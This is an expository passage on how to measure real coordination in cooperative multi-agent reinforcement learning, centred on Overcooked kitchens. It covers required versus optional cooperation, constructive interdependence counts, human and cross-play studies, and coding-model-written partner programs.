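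Suppose teams trained with annealed bonuses deliver three more soups per episode than teams trained on the task reward alone, and the difference is consistent over ten seeds. That would be good evidence that the bonuses helped this learner complete this task with these partners and this much training. Changing any of these conditions could change the result, as the HSP figures for different kitchens show.

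A rise in the number of soups delivered is weaker evidence of better coordination than of better task completion. In the Overcooked layout Asymmetric Advantages, two cooks might each deliver three soups at first and five after training with a better shaping bonus. The team's total rises from six to ten, but if each cook has only learned a shorter route through its own kitchen, they are no better at working together.

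*Certifying cooperation* (2026) reports individual progress without much cooperation. Three agents have to leave a grid with coloured lasers, and the share of agents that reached the exit grew during training. By the end, exactly one agent got out in 20% to 34% of test episodes, depending on the set of layouts and the algorithm. Only 1% to 3% of episodes contained any cooperative event, and all three agents almost never escaped together.

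GARDEN's gain in Counter Circuit could also come from individual skill, because one cook can run that kitchen alone. In Forced Coordination, every additional soup requires both cooks, but they might still deliver more because each moves faster between the dispensers, the dividing counter and the pots, without changing how they pass things to each other.

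## Testing for coordination when tasks are completed

A team can have a high sparse return and no surplus bonus even if one cook did all the work. An evaluator therefore needs other evidence to tell whether the agents worked together.

In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people played Overcooked with an agent that could do most of the work alone. They tended to deliver dishes rather than put onions in pots, but this made no visible difference to the team's score. Pairs of people, by contrast, improved from episode to episode as they worked out shared strategies.

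### Required and optional cooperation

A solvable task has required cooperation if no single agent could solve it alone. If one agent could, cooperation is optional, or "non-required". *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) gives the formal definition and shows that deciding whether a task requires cooperation is intractable in general. It is easy in a small kitchen, where an evaluator only has to check whether one cook can reach the onions, dishes, pots and serving counter. One cook can reach them all in Counter Circuit, but neither cook can in Forced Coordination.

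In larger teams, the definition doesn't guarantee that every agent contributes. If a task needs two agents and the team has three, cooperation is required, but one agent can still do nothing. *Certifying cooperation* notes that the definition also assumes that agents act one after another and excludes goals about the agents themselves. It therefore doesn't directly fit Level-Based Foraging, where two agents must load an item at the same moment, or a task in which every agent has to reach an exit.

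### Constructive interdependence

To find cooperation in a record of play, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, look for actions by one teammate that make an action by the other possible. They describe actions in STRIPS, a notation from automated planning. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true beforehand, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. Two actions by different agents are interdependent if

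facts made true by the giver's action ⊆ preconditions of the receiver's action

The interdependence is constructive if it meets two more conditions. The object must end up as part of the goal, as an onion does in a served soup. The object also must not travel in a loop, meaning that the giver doesn't get it back later in the same state and the receiver hasn't held it in that state before.

Suppose cook A in Counter Circuit puts an onion on the central counter at step 10. This makes "onion on counter" true. At step 14, cook B picks up the onion, which is possible only because that fact is true. B puts it in a pot with two others and later serves the soup. A never gets the onion back and B had not held it before, so the handover counts as one constructive interdependence. Other endings count differently:

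| What happens after A puts the onion on the counter | Result |
|---|---|
| B adds it to a soup, and the team serves the soup | One constructive interdependence |
| B adds it to a soup that nobody serves | One non-constructive interdependence |
| B picks it up and puts it back, and A takes it again | Two non-constructive interdependencies |
| Nobody picks it up | No interdependence, but one ignored offer |

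The measure leaves out teamwork without a handover, such as stepping aside to let a partner pass. It may also miss cooperation between cooks who share a pot. If A puts in all three onions and B collects the soup, B depends on A. But the soup becomes ready because 20 steps have passed, so its readiness may not count as an effect of A's action.

### A scripted partner

Biswas and colleagues tested agents trained by four methods to work with unfamiliar partners: HSP, MEP, fictitious co-play (FCP) and COLE. The CooT ablation also included HSP and MEP. All four methods train the final agent mainly on task reward, with partners created beforehand through self-play. FCP uses finished agents and earlier versions of them as partners, while COLE maps which strategies work badly together and uses this map to guide training.

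In Counter Circuit, the researchers paired each agent with a program that only put onions on the central counter. The agent had to pick them up, put them in a pot and serve the soup. Over 50 runs, agents trained with HSP and FCP ignored every onion and delivered nothing. Agents trained with COLE ignored 89% of the onions but still averaged 36 points, or 1.8 soups.

Those soups needed 5.4 onions, but COLE averaged only 0.6 constructive interdependencies, so it must have fetched nearly 90% of the onions itself. MEP delivered about 2.2 soups, which needed 6.5 onions. Its number of constructive interdependencies is 0.83 in the results table and 1.83 in the text, but under either figure it also fetched most of its onions itself.

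The researchers compare these counts with the level they would expect if both cooks followed the passing strategy. That level is 4.4 for COLE, 6.6 for MEP, and zero for HSP and FCP. It should be the same for all four if both cooks follow a fixed strategy, so it seems to depend on how many soups each agent delivered. Comparing the number of onions per soup would be clearer.

### The human study

Biswas and colleagues then recruited 36 people from their university, five of them for a pilot. Most had never played Overcooked. They played with the four agents in Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, and in Forced Coordination, where it is required. In the table below, the last column for each kitchen shows the number of constructive interdependencies per soup, counting every 20 points as one soup.

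| Agent playing with a person | Counter Circuit, return | Constructive | Per soup | Forced Coordination, return | Constructive | Per soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 56.9 | 11.4 | 4.0 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 44.1 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 60.6 | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 35.3 | 7.1 | 4.0 |

When paired with people, COLE scored higher in Counter Circuit than in Forced Coordination but had about a sixth as many constructive interdependencies. A reader who saw only the returns might conclude that COLE worked better with people in Counter Circuit, though it hardly cooperated with them there.

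The researchers also report that return and constructive interdependence correlate strongly in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). The strong correlation is almost automatic, because every soup in Forced Coordination needs three onions and a dish from the other side of the counter. The table shows almost exactly four handovers per soup, so counting handovers there adds little to counting soups.

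The agents ignored 70% to 98% of the objects that people offered them in Counter Circuit, and 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination. These shares are better evidence than the low totals because they show that people tried to pass objects and the agents often did not respond.

Some of the study's other figures need caution. When COLE played with a copy of itself in Forced Coordination, it earned 200 points, or ten soups, which would take at least 40 handovers, but the table lists about 37 of any kind. MEP's constructive counts are identical in the tables for self-play and for a program that imitates people, although its returns differ. In a 2025 version by Biswas and colleagues, the share of interdependencies started by the scripted partner is exactly 20 or 30 percentage points lower for three of the four agents. None of this affects the contrast between the two kitchens in the human study.

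### When few handovers are efficient

A low number of handovers does not prove poor teamwork. Suppose one cook needs 12 steps to carry an onion around the central counter, while passing it takes each cook 4 steps, which saves 4 steps in total. If the giver has to wait 5 steps for the receiver, passing takes 13 steps and carrying is better. So two cooks who each run their own pot may be dividing the work sensibly.

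The self-play results are consistent with this. In Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP each earned 120 points when paired with copies of themselves, but COLE had 10.2 constructive interdependencies and HSP had 1.8. If both figures are right, COLE's additional handovers did not increase the number of soups delivered.

Biswas and colleagues also trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents for 5 million steps with a bonus for constructive interdependence, weighted at 0.3. The agents passed more objects usefully, while their task reward stayed about the same. The researchers present this as a way to teach cooperation without lowering task reward. The result also suggests that a lack of handovers did not limit the number of soups, at least with the training partners. Sheng and Paleja's handoff bonus, by comparison, roughly halved the return. The constructive interdependence bonus may have done better because its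 rule against loops removes the reward for passing an onion back and forth.

*Certifying cooperation* notes that a low cooperation score can mean either that cooperation was unnecessary or that the team failed to cooperate. Its method also examines the task to determine whether some or all successful solutions involve a given kind of help.

In Counter Circuit, an evaluator can compare the team with one competent cook working alone. Carroll and colleagues used a rough estimate of 180 points for one person in about 1,200 steps, or three soups per 400 steps. People in the human study delivered 3.8 soups with COLE and between 1.1 and 2.5 with the other three agents. If those games also lasted 400 steps, people with COLE did slightly better than one person might alone, and people with the other agents did worse. Those three agents may therefore have been worse than no partner, which makes efficient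 division of labour an unlikely explanation for their few handovers.

### Tests with new partners

Handovers with a familiar partner can also depend on habits that nobody else shares. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained two programs to imitate the players, each on a different half of the games. They used one program as a training partner and the other as a test partner.

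Agents trained in self-play did very well together but much worse with the test partner, often no better than a program that imitated people. Agents that had trained with the first imitator did much better. A test with 60 people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The researchers had removed 41 games, including many in which people mainly tried to provoke or obstruct the agent. With those games included, the advantage of imitator-trained agents over self-play agents narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

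Training with a human-like partner did not always produce a useful teammate either. Carroll and colleagues describe agents that let a competent imitator earn the reward alone, and another in the Asymmetric Advantages layout that still left most of the hard work to the imitator after the full training procedure.

In the same kitchen, a self-play agent that had learned to use only the top pot waited beside it for a person to collect the soup, while the person was filling the bottom pot. The agent may have relied on a convention that the person didn't share, or it may not have learned what to do because it had never seen a game in which someone used the bottom pot. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, partly because planning programs, which can handle any situation, also did badly with the imitator.

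### Unfamiliar states or incompatible habits

*OvercookedV2* illustrates the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, and Bob has to name the animal. Each button lights one of its two bulbs, the even-numbered one for one animal and the odd-numbered one for the other. Bob can identify the animal from any button's bulbs, so the players don't need a shared convention. But if Bob trains with an Alice who always presses the same button, he never learns what the other bulbs mean and fails with a new Alice. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

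The researchers tested whether the same thing happens in Overcooked. In each kitchen, they trained ten agents separately in ordinary self-play. They then trained ten more whose episodes started from states that had come up when differently trained agents played together. The software collected these states by saving every tenth one from the mixed games, and refreshed the collection ten times during training. The agents still trained only with their own partners, for the same total number of steps.

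The table shows average returns over 500 test episodes. Cross-play is the average over all pairs of separately trained agents.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Varied starts: self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
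| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

Training from varied starting states closed 87% of the gap in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. *OvercookedV2* attributes the drop with new partners largely to unfamiliar states, and the Forced Coordination result supports this well. Most of the gap remained in Coordination Ring, so incompatible habits may still matter there, such as which way each cook walks around the ring. The saved states may also have taught the agents about other agents' habits, since a plate left on a particular counter shows where someone tends to put plates.

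The finding could also explain the ignored onions in Biswas and colleagues' tests. A partner that keeps putting onions on the counter may leave the kitchen in a state the agent has never seen. *OvercookedV2* describes agents that stood in a corner, or kept putting an onion down and picking it up, after people had left plates on several counters. An evaluator could place onions on the counter before a game between familiar partners and see whether the agent uses them. If it does not, the problem is probably the state of the kitchen rather than the new partner.

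### Do the benchmarks need coordination?

If agents can do well with strangers just by being familiar with more situations, a high cross-play score in the original kitchens is weak evidence that they can adapt to a partner. *OvercookedV2* therefore adds kitchens in which agents see only their surroundings and one of them can't see which recipe the team has to cook. That agent has to learn the recipe from its partner's behaviour, a button that reveals it for a small penalty, or whether a delivery succeeded. Wrong deliveries lose points. Training from varied starting states did not solve the problem of playing with strangers in these kitchens. In one of them, agents trained this way earned 156 points in self-play and −17 in cross-play.

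Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined how agents coordinate in 37 scenarios from common benchmarks. They trained standard algorithms with ten seeds and analysed the records of play. One of their measures asks how much agent A's past helps to predict agent B's next action:

influence of A on B = uncertainty given B's past − uncertainty given both pasts

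If B's own past leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and adding A's past reduces it to 0.9 bits, A's past accounts for 10% of that uncertainty. The researchers count an effect as present if it is larger than the average in records with each agent's actions shuffled.

| What the probe found | Original Overcooked | OvercookedV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory improves the return | 0 of 5 | 0 of 11 |
| A teammate's private information helps predict actions | 1 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
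| Actions at the same moment depend on each other | 5 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| One agent's past helps predict the other's actions | 2 of 5 | 11 of 11 |

In the original kitchens, agents usually matched their actions at the same moment, which can come from fixed roles or routines. One agent's past helped to predict what the other did next in only two of the five original kitchens, but in all 11 redesigned ones, so the redesign changed how agents coordinate.

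Memory improved the return in only 43% of the 37 scenarios, although researchers often use these benchmarks to test reasoning from incomplete information. But the probes describe what particular agents learned, so they don't establish what a task requires. For example, a kitchen task can require handovers even if the agents make them in a fixed routine. The probes also measure statistical links rather than causes.

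### Coding agents in OvercookedV2

In 2025, *OvercookedV2* concluded that its hardest kitchens would need new training methods. By November 2026, general-purpose language models could write programs that work well with unfamiliar partners there. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model the rules and up to two hours to write, test and revise a program for both cooks. Each model did this six times, starting afresh each time with a differently worded prompt. Each model was told to write a program that would work with independently written partners, but it could not see the programs from other runs. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote some alternative partners and tested its program with them.

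The table compares earlier methods with the programs Claude Fable 5.1 wrote. In all three cross-play columns, the paired agents come from separate runs of the same method.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play training: cross-play | Best earlier method: cross-play | Claude Fable 5.1: self-play | Claude Fable 5.1: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 | 200 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 62 | 212 | 203 |
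| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | 46 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | 83 | 158 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | −81 | 7 | 174 | 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | −30 | 23 | 231 | 218 |

The Test-Time kitchens give the strongest evidence of coordination. One cook sees the recipe, and the other has to infer which of two recipes is correct from its partner's movements and the results of deliveries. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so guessing would earn about zero on average. A cross-play return of 218 therefore can't come from one competent cook who ignores its partner.

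Runs of the same model may share habits, which would make their programs easier to coordinate with than unfamiliar partners. However, programs written by different models also worked together better than agents from separate runs of any earlier method. Prior knowledge of the benchmark might also help. The Claude models questioned could name all six kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra could name none, and its programs still beat every earlier method in cross-play.

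Chirra and colleagues also designed two new kitchens. In one, Block Grid, agents trained the ordinary way scored 90 points in self-play and 31 in cross-play, while GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 74 and 66. An evaluator who looked only at self-play would have preferred the ordinarily trained agents, even though they worked less well with others.

When Chirra and colleagues instead asked models to maximise self-play return, the more capable models wrote programs with higher self-play returns and larger drops in cross-play. A large drop can therefore reflect the designer's instructions rather than a limit on the model's ability. These kitchens are simulations without human players, and good cross-play between programs does not guarantee good teamwork with people.

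### Four tests for a finished team

The simplest test is to train agents by the same method in a kitchen that requires cooperation, such as Forced Coordination, where every soup needs both cooks. Since Overcooked agents are often trained in only one kitchen, this usually tests the training method rather than the team already trained. It also doesn't show whether the agents would cooperate if they could make soup alone.

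To measure how much each cook can do alone, the evaluator replaces its partner with an idle one, placed where it blocks nothing. Suppose the normal team delivers six soups. If one cook delivers six alone and the other none, the first could be doing all the work. If each delivers three, they may be working independently. If each delivers only two, the team delivers two more soups than the cooks' solo totals combined, which suggests that they help each other.

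An idle partner may also be unfamiliar to an agent, so a low solo score doesn't prove that the agent lacks the skills. An agent with a high solo score may still be willing to cooperate. For example, a program that Claude Opus 5 wrote for Demo Cook Simple normally waits until the partner who can see the recipe starts a soup, and cooks alone only if that partner stays inactive for a long time.

Swapping partners tests whether an agent can still coordinate without its usual partner. The evaluator should pair every agent with every other, including partners trained with different bonuses, and report each pair's result. The cross-play average of 59 in Counter Circuit, for example, combined pairs that played well with pairs that failed completely. To find out why a pair failed, the evaluator can restart the game from where the pair got stuck, replacing the new partner with the agent's usual one.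 If the usual pair also gets stuck, the agent probably can't handle that state, but if they recover, the new partner's habits are the more likely problem.

Counts of accepted and ignored handovers show where teamwork fails. For each object a cook puts on a shared counter, the log should record whether the partner needed it, whether the partner took it and whether it ended up in a served soup. A drop in the number of objects offered suggests a problem with the supplier. A growing pile of onions suggests a problem with the receiver, but only if a pot had room for them.
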